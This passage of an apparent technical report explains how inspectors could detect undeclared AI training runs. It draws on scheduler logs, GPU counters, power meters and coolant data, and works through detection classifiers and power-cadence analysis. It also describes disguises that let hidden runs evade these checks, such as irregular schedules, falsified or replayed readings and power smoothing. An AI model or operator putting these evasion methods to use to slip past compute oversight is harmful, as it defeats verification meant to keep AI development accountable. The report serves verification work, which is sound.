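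Some faults take several companies to diagnose. At full scale, the Korean training job at first took more than eight hours to load its data. SK Telecom ran the cloud service, Upstage built the model, Lablup supplied the scheduler, Nvidia the chips and VAST Data the storage. No single company's measurements explained the delay, but when the companies compared their records on one timeline, they found that the job was making a very large number of small, scattered reads, and they cut the loading time to under eight minutes. People at all five companies therefore had some evidence of what the cluster was doing.

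The most revealing repair that Salpekar and colleagues describe is tracing the source of wrong or invalid numbers in the calculations, because nobody could do that work while believing that the job was inference. These errors interrupted the 32,000-chip job 37 times, and staff traced them to seven servers in investigations that took from hours to days. In one case, they found 32 corrupted weights out of 2 trillion and used the weights' position in the model to identify the server that held them.

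Smaller teams tend to have less automation. The developers of K2, a model with 65 billion weights, had hardware trouble almost every week on 480 chips, according to *LLM360 K2* (2025). They kept four spare servers, and after a failure they replaced the broken server with a spare and relaunched the job from its last checkpoint. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes a team that had to submit a new job by hand after each interruption. Once the cluster had opened to other users, the job also had to wait until enough servers were free.

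New training software may make failures less conspicuous. Salpekar and colleagues divide a job into groups of thousands of chips, and when a chip fails, only its group restarts while the others keep training. At about 100,000 chips, this cut the pause after a failure from ten minutes to three. But they say ordinary synchronized training works well up to 32,000 chips, so an operator has little need for the method in a run on 1,000. A run that size would also be smaller than one of these groups, so a failure would still stop all of it.

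### The proposed workload log

A scheduler records how many chips a job used, but it doesn't reliably record what the job was for. The log that Dean and Larsen propose would include that purpose. Each entry would also give the GPU-hours, the type of chip and the dates, plus details that depend on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | Who ran it | What it ran | Links to other work |
|---|---|---|---|
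| Research and development | Owner | Code and datasets | Jobs and AI agents it started; the agent that started it |
| Inference for customers | API key or login | Model, tokens, transcript | Whether it feeds into training |
| Inference inside the company | API key | Model, tokens, transcript | Whether it feeds into training; research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner | Model, tokens, transcript | The work it monitors |

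The company would omit transcripts from customers whose data it has promised not to keep. It would then classify the entries using both AI and human review, and might publish its totals every two weeks.

If the company declared "heron" as inference, the log would have to name a model and a number of tokens, which staff could compare with what they had seen the chips do. The log would also help with reinforcement learning, where Dean and Larsen class the rollouts as inference inside the company but the draft treaty counts the whole process as training. A verifier could use the field that marks work feeding into training to link the rollouts to the rest of the run. The log's links to AI agents would help when the user named in the scheduler is an automated account that starts jobs for many people.

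The company would write these entries itself, so a false one could look just like a true one. Lifland says that auditors have to check both that the computing they can see was used as claimed and that there isn't more that they can't see. Scheduler records can help with the first. An auditor could compare the GPU-hours in the scheduler records with those in the log and ask about any chips that the scheduler had allocated but the log left out, though this wouldn't find a cluster missing from both.

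Dean and Larsen also want the company to publish its totals where false reporting carries a penalty, starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires. An engineer who saw a mismatch could then point to a specific public statement that appeared wrong.

### Where the records fall short

Many engineers can see only part of the job history. Slurm administrators can stop users without administrator rights from seeing each other's jobs, and sites often do this for routine confidentiality. Code names are also common, so a job name like "heron" isn't suspicious in itself. Kubernetes deletes its event records after an hour by default, so the history may be short unless the operator copies them elsewhere.

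A large job is easiest to recognize on a cluster that also runs many small ones. More than 90% of the jobs that Kokolis and colleagues studied used less than one server, while jobs on about 4,000 chips made up less than 1% of the total but used 12% of the computing. A dedicated cluster has few other jobs to compare it with. The training job on the Korean cluster held 60 of the 63 servers about 97% of the time. If an operator gives a team its own cluster and scheduler, staff who use the shared scheduler may see only that some servers have left the pool.

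Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) say in *Governing Through the Cloud* that a cloud company that can't see a customer's job records will still have at least billing information and basic technical data on how its hardware is used. They think this is probably enough to recognize large-scale training and estimate its compute. To check more detailed facts, such as what data a model was trained on, the company would need access to the customer's code and data.

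Several ordinary kinds of work can look like training in a scheduler's records.

| Work | How it resembles training | How it usually differs |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific simulation | Starts on all chips together, runs for weeks, saves checkpoints, restarts as a unit | Belongs to a research group and runs known scientific software |
| Batch inference | Keeps many chips busy day and night | Consists of separate tasks, so a failed server stops only its own; writes results instead of large checkpoints |
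| Model evaluation | Uses many chips and serves no customers | Runs as many small jobs that end within hours |
| Hardware testing | Loads every chip at the same moment | Runs under an administrator's account, for hours or days, on new or repaired servers |

Simulations are the hardest jobs to distinguish from training runs, because they can match them in size, duration, checkpoints and response to failure. The job's command and script are more useful here than its pattern. Developers often evaluate each new checkpoint, so a batch of small jobs that starts soon after every large write to storage suggests that someone is training a model.

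A job that really is training may still be legal, so an inspector needs to compare its dates, chips and GPU-hours with the runs the operator has declared.

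## Reading GPU counters and utilization dashboards

Scheduler records show which chips a job held and for how long. GPU counters, which are readings from each chip, show how hard those chips were working. On Nvidia hardware, an engineer logged in to a server can print the basic readings by running `nvidia-smi`. Many operators also run Nvidia's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) to collect more detailed readings, and a companion program, DCGM Exporter, to send them to a central database that feeds the dashboards.

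Nvidia's *DCGM Exporter Metrics* lists the readings the exporter sends by default. Many of them concern hardware health. The ones in this table help show what a chip is doing.

| Counter | What it measures | Sent by default |
|---|---|---|
| GPU utilization | Share of time in which at least one program was running on the chip | Yes |
| Memory utilization | Share of time in which the chip was reading or writing its memory | Yes |
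| Memory used | How much of the chip's memory is taken | Yes |
| Power, temperature, clock speeds | Watts, degrees, and cycles per second | Yes |
| PCIe traffic | Data moving between the chip and the rest of its server | Yes |
| NVLink traffic | Data moving directly between neighboring chips | Yes |
| Tensor activity | Share of cycles in which the matrix-multiplication circuits were active | Yes |
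| SM activity | Share of time in which the chip's processing units had work assigned, averaged over all of them | No |

Some dashboards also show which job each reading belongs to. Facebook Research's *nvml_monitor* documents Meta's open-source cluster monitor, which records the Slurm job's name, owner and size alongside the chip's power and utilization. An engineer using such a dashboard could see that the job called "heron" holds 1,024 chips, all close to full power.

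Most dashboards update too slowly to show individual training steps, which repeat about once a second. Nvidia's exporter takes a reading every 30 seconds by default, according to *DCGM Exporter*, and Meta's monitor takes one every 10 seconds and publishes once a minute. An engineer with access to the server can use DCGM to take up to ten readings a second, but would need a reason to do so.

### What 100% utilization means

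GPU utilization is the most familiar number on the dashboard and one of the least informative. Nvidia's *nvmlUtilization_t* defines it as the percentage of the last sample period, which lasts a second or less, in which one or more kernels (programs that run on the chip) were running. An H100 has 132 processing units, and a kernel that kept only one of them busy for the whole period would still produce a reading of 100%.

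The utilization reading can also stay high while a chip is stalled or waiting for other chips, as the Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference* notes. CoreWeave's *Measuring MFU and job performance*, a guide for its cloud customers, warns that the number doesn't even clearly show whether a training job is running well. A training run, a busy chatbot and an overnight document-processing job can all produce readings close to 100%.

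Comparing utilization with power helps a little in identifying training. A fully utilized chip draws a fraction of the power when moving data that it draws when multiplying matrices (Uptime Institute, 2025). A chip at 100% utilization and low power is therefore probably doing little arithmetic. If its power is high, it could be training a model, but it could also be processing long prompts or answering many users at once.

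More detailed counters leave the same ambiguity. The Kempner Institute, an AI research center at Harvard, publishes a dashboard that sorts chips into 12 kinds of work. According to the institute's *Workload Classification & Health States*, the dashboard labels a chip "tensor-heavy compute" when its tensor activity is at least 50% and its SM activity is at least 60%, and this label means either training or large-scale inference. None of the 12 labels means training alone.

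### Estimating compute from two counters

The detailed counters are better at showing how much computing a chip has done. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, show that two of them are enough for an estimate:

share of peak rate ≈ tensor activity × (clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

The method requires no information from the developer. It works because nearly all of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. An H100's maximum clock speed for this work is 1,830 megahertz.

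The night-shift engineer lacked this number when estimating the compute of 3,000 chips over nine days. If the dashboard had shown average tensor activity of 45% and an average clock speed of 1,650 megahertz for that period, the chips would have run at about 41% of their peak rate. H100s doing 16-bit arithmetic at that rate would have done about 9.4 × 10^23 operations.

Pedersen and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, compared their estimate with the utilization that developers' own software reported for 608 training jobs. For the 33 jobs on 2,944 chips, which is close to the size of the engineer's cluster, the two figures differed by an average of 2.6 percentage points. An error of that size would put the engineer's total between about 8.8 × 10^23 and 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP. That range is much narrower than the 7 × 10^23 to 1.2 × 10^24 that came from guessing the utilization, but the engineer still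 couldn't say whether the run had passed the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP.

The 608 jobs averaged 25% utilization, well below the 40% that is a reasonable guess for a well-tuned run. At 25%, the engineer's chips would have done about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP. An engineer who has the counters should use them instead of assuming a typical figure.

The counters can also reveal errors in the figures developers report. The reported utilization for one job on 288 chips was 54%, but the counters implied 26%. Pedersen and colleagues traced the difference to the training software, which had overcounted the model's operations about threefold. An honest mistake of that size could hide other work from a verifier that relied on the developer's figure.

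The estimate can run high because it includes operations that don't count toward model FLOP, such as recomputed forward passes. It also gives only a share of the chip's peak rate, and that peak depends on the number format. Some newer chips have separate counters for 8-bit and 16-bit work, which would identify the format if the operator collects them.

A dashboard that takes infrequent readings is good enough for this purpose. In tests by Pedersen and colleagues, the average of readings taken every 30 seconds was within about 0.2 percentage points of the average of readings taken every second. But the method works equally well for inference, so the result doesn't show whether the chips were training.

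### The same tokens, three times the arithmetic

To tell training from inference, an engineer can compare the amount of computation with the number of tokens processed. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token, while inference takes about 2.

Suppose a server with eight H100s runs a model with 70 billion weights and handles 8,000 tokens a second, counting both prompts and answers. Inference would need about 1.4 × 10^14 operations a second from each chip, or 14% of its peak rate. Training at the same token rate would need 42%. If the request dashboard shows 8,000 tokens a second but the counters imply 42%, serving those requests accounts for only a third of the arithmetic.

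The counters alone can't show this, because a server handling three times as many tokens would also reach 42%. Site reliability engineers usually have the token counts, while cluster-operations staff have the detailed counters, so comparing them may take two people. They would also have to rule out innocent causes, such as some methods of speeding up generation that process draft tokens and then discard many of them.

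Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, argue that the energy difference between training and inference limits how well an operator can disguise training. The operator can spread the extra energy use over a longer time or train less, but cannot make training use as little energy as inference without giving up the weight updates.

### Training a classifier on the counters

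Rahman and Tajdari tested whether software could recognize training from nine basic counters: GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory used, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction. They read each counter once a second during 1,404 runs of 162 workloads. The runs used nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200, and took about 117 GPU-hours in total.

| Kind of work | Runs | Examples |
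|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 | Image models; language models with up to 70 billion weights |
| Disguised training | 421 | 20 families of disguise |
| Inference | 352 | Language models with up to 671 billion weights; image and speech models |
| Other | 185 | Scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering, idle chips |

They divided the readings into overlapping 30-second windows and calculated 166 numbers for each, such as the average power, how much it varied, whether it rose and fell at regular intervals, and how quickly memory filled up. The classifier was a random forest of 400 decision trees. Each tree classifies a window through a series of yes-or-no tests on those numbers, and the forest combines the trees' votes.

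Changes over time matter because a single average can't separate training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari also ran 286 non-training configurations on an H100 and measured how much arithmetic each did per byte fetched from memory. In 101 of them, the result fell within the range for training.

Across the whole collection, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It recognized 98.9% of the windows that contained training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of those that didn't. When trained on data from eight of the GPU models, it was more than 99% accurate on the ninth. A classifier trained on data from only one GPU model did much worse on some others, so a verifier would need examples from several.

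Rahman and Tajdari also measured how well the classifier would do against a new disguise, which the 98.2% figure doesn't show. They withheld each family of disguises in turn, trained the classifier on the rest, and tested it on the withheld family.

| Disguised training the classifier had not seen | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Average of the 18 families whose designers had not studied the classifier | 95.2% |
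| Average of all 20 families | 92.2% |
| The two families whose designers had studied the classifier | 43% and 87% |
| The four families that used several GPUs | 99.6–100% |

These averages weight every family equally and hide some poor results. The classifier detected only 59% of runs in one family, which manipulated the chip's utilization. It detected every run from families already in its training data, so a verifier that kept collecting examples would have an advantage over an operator that reused an old disguise.

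The result for several GPUs matters most for a treaty, because even a run of 10^22 FLOP would occupy ten H100s for a month. Rahman and Tajdari attribute it to traffic between chips, which is hard to conceal. None of their nine counters measures NVLink traffic, though, so the classifier must have detected some of it indirectly, perhaps through dips in power and utilization. Their largest test used eight chips in one server. It is unknown whether the result holds for a thousand chips in 125 servers, although more chips should mean more traffic to hide.

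They also argue that disguising a run would slow it too much to be practical for the largest models, but give no figures. The argument is weaker for a run at the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP. An operator with 100,000 H100s could finish such a run in a month on a tenth of its chips, even with a tenfold slowdown.

### Eighty-eight false flags a day

With a false-positive rate of 3.06% per 30-second window, a single chip running only inference would produce about 88 false flags a day, since a day contains 2,880 windows. A declared inference cluster of 4,000 chips would produce about 350,000 a day.

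Most flags would therefore be wrong wherever training is rare. If 100 of a site's 10,000 chips were training, the classifier would flag about 99 of them in any one window, along with about 303 of the other 9,900. Only about a quarter of the flagged chips would be training.

The usual remedy is to wait for several flags close together. If the errors were independent, three or more flags in five successive windows would occur by chance about 0.03% of the time, or less than once a day per chip. Operators already use similar rules to predict hardware failures. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) describes one for a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs, which records 54 readings for each chip. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, applied a three-in-five rule to readings from an external current probe and had one false alarm in 8.8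 hours on a single GPU. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if that rate held, 4,000 chips would raise about 11,000 false alarms a day.

Comparing flags across chips helps more. If the night-shift engineer's 3,000 chips were doing inference and the errors were random, about 92 would show a flag at any moment, and they would mostly be different chips each time. If the chips were training, about 2,970 would show a flag, and the flags would begin and end together.

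Errors may not be random, however. If the classifier mistakes one type of inference for training, it will flag every chip running that type of inference for as long as the work continues. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that they didn't test inference servers with many simultaneous users, which an operator hiding a run would probably claim to be running. Before relying on a classifier, a verifier should measure how often it flags chips known to be serving customers at the same site.

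### What a person can see on a graph

We can't estimate an engineer's accuracy from the classifier's, because an engineer looking at a dashboard doesn't calculate 166 numbers every 30 seconds. No published study appears to have tested whether people can tell training from inference by looking at a graph of GPU counters.

The closest evidence is *ARFBench* (2026), which tests AI models and human experts on questions about graphs from software incidents. The experts tended to make mistakes about fine visual detail. If the same is true of GPU graphs, engineers would read large features, such as 3,000 chips going idle together, more reliably than a faint, regular ripple in power.

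Another hint comes from logistic regression, the simplest method Rahman and Tajdari tried, which multiplies each of the 166 numbers by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It was 89.8% accurate, about eight percentage points below the random forest. A rule of thumb such as "high power and steady memory mean training" is even simpler and uses far fewer numbers.

Many chips stopping together is a better sign of training than steady memory use, because many inference programs also reserve most of a chip's memory when they start and keep it. Chips in a training run stop together when the run saves a checkpoint or loses a server. An engineer can see this on an ordinary dashboard by graphing the power or tensor activity of all the chips together, provided the stop lasts longer than the interval between readings.

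At some sites, engineers with access to a diagnostic dashboard can see directly that a job is training. *ARGUS* (2026) describes such a system for clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs, with a dashboard that shows how long each training step takes on every chip. An operator could keep a secret run off the system, but would then have more trouble finding the slow chips that delay it.

### Whether to trust the readings

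The main objection to relying on these counters is that the operator's own software reports them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that an operator could falsify the readings or replay old ones, so they favor a probe outside the chip. Rahman and Tajdari accept the objection. Their results assume that the operator can't alter the readings, replace them on the way to the verifier, or tamper with the classifier. Preventing all three would require hardware security features, which they leave to others to build. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that such features would give a verifier more confidence that a report came from the chips it was monitoring.

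The objection is weaker when the observer works inside the data center. A verifier may receive only a file that the operator has prepared, but cluster-operations staff can log in to a server and read its counters directly, before the data reaches the exporter, the database or anyone who might edit it. Nvidia's *Profiling* says that the detailed counters require administrator rights, which these staff often have. To mislead them, the operator would have to change the servers' software, which the staff themselves install and update.

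Staff can also check the readings with a program included in DCGM that puts a known load on a chip. In Nvidia's example, the program raises tensor activity to about 93%. If an engineer ran it on a repaired server and the dashboard showed almost no activity, the dashboard would be wrong about that server, either because of a fault or because someone had altered it.

A power meter provides a second check. Rahman and Tajdari measured a desktop computer at the wall socket during 49 workloads, and for the undisguised ones the GPU's reported power rose and fell roughly in step with the meter. Some disguises made the rest of the computer work harder, so that it drew 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 during ordinary work. The GPU counters showed none of this increase.

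Some engineers see GPU counters only on a central dashboard, so they depend on the same chain of software as an outside verifier. A tenant that rents whole servers may control the operating system and the monitoring, leaving the cloud company's staff with few readings or none. An inspector should therefore ask whether the engineer read the counters on the server or on a dashboard, and how much time passed between readings.

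Developers sometimes pause DCGM's detailed counters to use another measurement tool, which leaves those counters blank for every chip on the server until someone turns collection back on. A blank afternoon on one server is ordinary, but if the counters stayed blank for three weeks on all 128 servers running a single job, an inspector should ask who paused them and which tool they were using.

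## Reading power and cooling data

Power meters keep working when someone pauses the GPU counters, and changing a server's software doesn't change the meter's readings. Most meters report too slowly to show the one-second rhythm of a training run, but they do show how much power a room uses, whether the load falls at night, and when it stops.

### From the chip to the utility

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes the power system at a Meta site with about 83,000 Blackwell chips. Each of the site's five buildings uses around 30 megawatts. Main switchboards, rated at about 3 megawatts each, take power from the utility and pass it to smaller switchboards, which feed panels rated at 197.5 kilowatts. Each panel supplies a few racks. Meta budgets about 49 kilowatts for each rack of 36 chips. Other sites use different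 names for the equipment, and many have power distribution units that measure the power going to each rack or even each socket.

How often staff can get a reading depends on the level and the site. *Collecting Infrastructure-Level Measures for Energy Analysis in Modern Computing Infrastructures* (Pasianotto, Cozzini and Tosato, 2026) gives the intervals for Orfeo, a research data center in Trieste with about 70 servers. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) used rack data from the cloud company Nebius. Figures for the utility's side are in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, and in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026), a review of 160 documents.

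| Where the reading comes from | Interval | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Server's management controller | 1 second | Pasianotto and colleagues |
| Power supplies in the rack | Averaged over 1 second, logged every few seconds | Ardestani and colleagues |
| Rack power meter | 20 seconds or 1 minute | *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* |
| Each socket of a rack's distribution unit | 30 seconds | Pasianotto and colleagues |
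| Critical electrical equipment | As often as every 3 seconds | Ardestani and colleagues |
| Meters on the whole facility | 30 seconds | Pasianotto and colleagues |
| Utility's comparison of planned and actual use | 5 to 15 minutes | Choukse and colleagues |
| Recorders on the power grid | 30 or 60 readings a second | Cheerla |

Orfeo's staff wanted every reading once a second, but the distribution units and facility meters respond too slowly to provide that reliably. Pasianotto and colleagues also warn that ordinary monitoring systems allow gaps in the data and store older data in less detail. An inspector who arrives a month after an incident may find only averages.

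A small mismatch between power readings at different levels of the power distribution system isn't evidence of hidden equipment, because two meters on the same circuit can disagree through measurement error alone. The power supplies in Meta's racks consistently report more power than the racks use, so Meta corrects their readings against the more accurate sensors on the panels. Readings from server management controllers can differ from those of an external meter by around 5%.

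A run also becomes harder to see at each level above the rack. A run at the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP needs about 400 Blackwell chips for 29 days. At Meta's site, the chips would fill 12 racks and use about 0.6 megawatts, which is a fifth of one main switchboard's capacity, 2% of a building's load and 0.4% of the site's. A technician who reads the switchboard could notice the run starting, but ordinary changes in load would hide it on the utility's bill.

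### The iteration cadence

Power rises and falls with each training step, a pattern called the iteration cadence, and the swings can be very large. Choukse and colleagues explain that a chip draws close to its maximum power while computing, but can fall almost to its idle level while it exchanges gradients. In the paper's power trace from a large training job on H100 servers, most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 hertz, which corresponds to swings lasting from five seconds down to a third of a second.

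The cadence is visible outside the server because the chips are synchronized. If 100 servers each swing by 1 kilowatt at the same moment, their combined power swings by 100 kilowatts. But if they swing independently, the rises and falls mostly cancel, and the total typically varies by about 10 kilowatts, because the sum of independent variations grows only with the square root of their number. Copies of a chatbot answer different users, so their power use varies independently.

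An engineer can look for training with a heat map that has one row for each chip, time along the bottom, and color showing power. In Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*, ordinary data center work makes a random pattern on such a map, while training makes vertical bars because all the chips change power together. The readings have to be frequent enough to capture the training steps.

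Sources differ slightly on whether inference can produce similar power fluctuations. The Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) says it doesn't. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) says more cautiously that inference may run on smaller synchronized groups of servers and so cause smaller fluctuations. The second view is safer for an inspector to rely on, because running inference on a large batch of documents can put many servers through the same cycle at once.

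### Why operators try to smooth it

Operators already know about the cadence because it can damage the power grid. Long transmission lines, neighboring power plants and turbine shafts each have natural frequencies at which a small repeated push builds into a large oscillation. Choukse and colleagues put these frequencies below 1 hertz for transmission lines, at about 1 to 2.5 hertz for neighboring plants, and from about 7 hertz upward for turbine shafts. In January 2019, an unstable generating unit in Florida set off an oscillation that continued until operators disconnected the unit. The source of that disturbance was about 200 megawatts, and Choukse and colleagues warn that synchronized training jobs could produce larger swings.

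Utilities have begun to monitor these power swings and set limits on them. Dominion, a utility in Virginia, recorded swings at about 0.4 hertz and at first took them for a grid stability problem. According to Cheerla, a year of high-speed measurements traced them to repeating cycles in data center workloads. Southern Company, another American utility, now limits a facility's swings to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 hertz. A verifier could ask the utility for evidence, since its recorders are outside the data center operator's control and fast enough to capture these cycles.

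This would help only with very large runs. 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts. If their draw falls by 30% in every training step, the swing is 21 megawatts, about twice Southern Company's limit. The power draw of a run at the 10^24 cap on 1,000 H100s would swing by only 0.2 megawatts, and the utility would have no reason to investigate.

To stay within such limits, operators smooth the power in three ways, all of which weaken the evidence of training.

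| Method | How it works | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Extra calculations | Software gives the chips filler work when their power would otherwise dip | Removed the training pulses at a Meta site, with less than a 3% effect on performance |
| Settings on the chip | The chip holds a minimum power and limits how fast its power can change | Used 10.5% more energy in a simulation with a minimum of 90% |
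| Energy storage | Batteries or capacitors charge during the dips and discharge during the peaks | Wastes little energy, but costs more to install |

The second method is available on Nvidia's GB200. Choukse and colleagues point out that it leaves some variation, because the minimum can't exceed 90% of the chip's rated power and brief peaks can reach at least 110%. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) notes that storage in the rack stops the swing from spreading beyond the rack but doesn't reduce it at its source. A meter between the storage and the chips would still show it.

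Smoothing can itself be evidence of training, because training is the main reason it exists. An inspector could ask why an operator needs it on a cluster that serves a chatbot. Meta's software applies smoothing to individual jobs, so staff who can read a job's settings may see that it is on. The GB200 has a counter that tracks wear on its smoothing feature, and an operator would need to explain heavy wear on chips declared for inference. The explanation could be innocent, such as a company policy that applies the same settings to every chip or a cluster that used to train models legally.

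Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* says the built-in power-smoothing features last one to two years, depending on use, which is one reason the company also smooths power in software. Choukse and colleagues, who include Nvidia staff, call the expected life reasonable for a chip that operators typically keep for five years, but say that only experience will show whether it is.

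### How fast a meter has to be

A meter that averages its readings also smooths the cadence. For a simple wave, the share of the swing that remains is

share kept = |sin(π × f × T)| ÷ (π × f × T)

where f is the frequency in hertz and T is the averaging time in seconds. Take a swing that repeats once a second. If the meter averages over half a second, π × f × T is about 1.57 and its sine is 1, so the meter keeps 64% of the swing. If it averages over 60 seconds, π × f × T is about 188. A sine is never larger than 1, so the swing shrinks by a factor of about 190 or more. At exactly 1 hertz it disappears, because every minute contains 60 complete cycles.

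If the 3,000 chips that the night-shift engineer watched were H100s in a training run, they would draw about 2.1 megawatts, and a 30% dip in power during each step would be a swing of 630 kilowatts. A meter that recorded half-second averages would show a swing of about 400 kilowatts, but one that recorded one-minute averages would show at most 3.3 kilowatts, which is less than five chips draw.

One-second averages are nearly as bad. They remove a 1-hertz swing completely and keep only 11% of one at 0.9 hertz. Meta's rack meters report one-second averages, although the measuring circuit in each power supply produces a reading every tenth of a second. Those faster readings could show the cadence, but the averaging discards them before they reach a log.

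Some meters take a snapshot instead of an average. Snapshots taken every 30 seconds preserve the size of the swing, but each one falls at an arbitrary point in the cycle, so the graph looks noisy. An engineer can see that the power varies but not that it varies once a second. A meter needs to take at least two readings per cycle to show the rhythm directly.

### Finding the cadence at a facility meter

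Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a verifier could detect training from a single meter on a whole facility. They simulated the facility because they had no measurements from a real one. In each simulation, one large job used 90% of the computing power, alongside four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs. The software had to classify the large job as training or inference from five minutes of power readings.

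Training runs are harder to detect because their cadence drifts. One overheating chip or congested cable can slow the whole run for seconds or hours. A test that looks for a strong signal at one fixed frequency detected 98% of training runs when the cadence didn't drift, but only 23% when it typically wandered by 0.4 hertz.

Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method that sonar operators and astronomers use to follow a faint, wandering tone. It works as follows:

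1. Divide the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. In each frame, measure how strongly the power varies at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz, and compare each with the median for that frame.
3. Find the path through the frames that has the best score, choosing one frequency per frame.
4. Report training if that score exceeds a threshold.

The score of a path is

score = (sum of signal strengths − sum of frequency steps) ÷ number of frames

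Signal strengths are on a logarithmic scale, and each move to the next frequency on the list counts as one step. A real cadence scores well because it is strong in every frame and its frequency changes slowly. Inference can produce a strong signal at one frequency in one frame, but the strongest frequency soon jumps elsewhere, and the penalty for following it cancels the gain.

The method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs at every level of drift, with the threshold set so that 1% of windows without a large training run caused a false alarm. It needed a meter that took at least two readings a second and averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Meters that filter out fast changes before sampling would need to take about 3.4 readings a second. Almost none of the routine logs in the table of intervals would meet these requirements, so a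 verifier would have to install its own meter or change how the operator's meters record data.

The meter would also have to cover a small enough part of the site. Kimpson and colleagues tested hidden runs that used as little as 20% of the facility's computing power, and the method detected every one. A run at the 10^24 cap would use about the same share of the computing power supplied by one of Meta's main switchboards. Nobody has shown that the method could find the same run from a meter for the whole site, where its share would be 0.4%.

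### Runs that try to hide

The simulations also covered eight kinds of disguise, at 46 settings in all. The method detected at least 95% of windows at 43 of those settings. The two most effective disguises both made the training schedule irregular. Kimpson and colleagues followed 200 simulated runs using each one for a day.

| | First disguise | Second disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute windows it hid | 55% | 73% |
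| Runs caught within an hour | 68% | 44% |
| Runs caught within six hours | 100% | 75% |
| Runs caught within a day | 100% | 87% |
| Extra compute to train an equally good model | 267% | 93% |

For the daily results, the software combined the evidence from successive windows and raised an alarm only when the total would have been very unlikely without training. Its target false-alarm rate was 0.1% per run, and it raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

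More time probably wouldn't help this test flag 25 of the 26 undetected runs that used the second disguise, because the evidence against them wasn't growing. The extra compute that the disguise requires is a better deterrent. An operator that needed 93% more compute would have to use 1.93 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model that normally takes 10^24. The run would need nearly twice as many GPU-hours, which the scheduler's records and the electricity bill would both show.

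However, Kimpson and colleagues made those measurements on a model with 30 million weights, thousands of times smaller than a leading model. Better tuning reduced the 93% to 81%, and nobody knows what the figure would be at full scale.

The detection rates are uncertain too, because all of the power data were synthetic. The training part of the simulation uses published measurements, such as a 30% fall in power while chips synchronize. The researchers designed the inference part themselves and haven't checked it against real traces. Measurements from one chip can't replace the missing data. On a single A100, the cadence changed the power by only about 0.4%, since there were no other chips to wait for.

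The method detects rhythm, so it can also mistake other rhythmic loads for training. In a separate test with the same kind of simulated data, three classifiers labeled several other loads as training at least 97% of the time. These included inference requests that arrived at regular intervals, a repeating calculation unrelated to AI, and the oscillation of a power controller. Real equipment can also produce such rhythms. Backup power units at a Virginia data center caused an oscillation of nearly 15 hertz for about two hours. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that a verifier keep a list of known rhythms at each site. Facilities staff could help compile it, because they know which pumps, controllers and backup systems cycle on and off.

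### What minute-level data still show

Without a faster meter, staff have to rely on changes that last a minute or more, such as changes in the size of the load. One-minute readings would show that 3,000 H100s had been running near full power for nine days, even if the operator reported them as idle.

The second is whether the load rises and falls with users' daily activity. A training run's load would stay level through the night. The chatbot in the invented scheduler extract used 944 chips at 13:00 and 304 at 04:00. If each busy chip draws 700 watts and each of the 640 chips idle at night draws 100, the chips' total power falls from about 660 kilowatts to 280. Even readings taken every 15 minutes would show that drop.

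A steady power load doesn't prove that the operator is training a model. The operator may have given spare chips to researchers overnight, or its users may live in many time zones. Comparing the load with the operator's declaration is most useful when the declared use implies a specific pattern. If an operator has declared a chatbot for nearby customers, its power use should fall after midnight. If it doesn't, an inspector can ask why.

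The third is how the load stops. The twenty-minute stop on the fourth night, when all 3,000 chips went idle together, would appear as about twenty low readings in a one-minute log. Smoothing changes the shape of the drop, because chips with a minimum power setting stay at that level for a while and then ramp down gradually.

A data center's demand on the grid can stop while its chips keep working, because the data center may switch to batteries and generators when the grid's voltage dips. In July 2026, about 3,800 megawatts of data center load in Virginia switched to backup supply after a single fault on a power line. Cheerla notes that the utility can't always tell from its meter readings whether a data center has made this switch or reduced its work. Facilities staff can tell by checking the generator logs or a meter inside the building.

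Checkpoints can leave a fainter mark in the power data. If the chips' power fell by two-thirds during an 18-second save like those on the Korean cluster, a one-minute average would dip by 20%, or by less if the save spanned two readings. A 20% dip every two hours or so, on all the racks of one job, would be good evidence of training. Software that saves in the background would make the dips smaller.

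Staff should measure power as close to the chips as they can, because readings taken farther away include other equipment. For one language-model service at Orfeo, total energy use was 2.4 to 4.6 times what the GPU counters recorded. The difference went to processors, fans, idle equipment and cooling.

### Heat and coolant

Almost all of the electricity that a chip uses becomes heat, which gives facilities staff a second way to check the load. In a liquid-cooled rack, they can calculate the heat from the coolant:

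heat in kilowatts = flow in kilograms per second × 4.2 × temperature rise in °C

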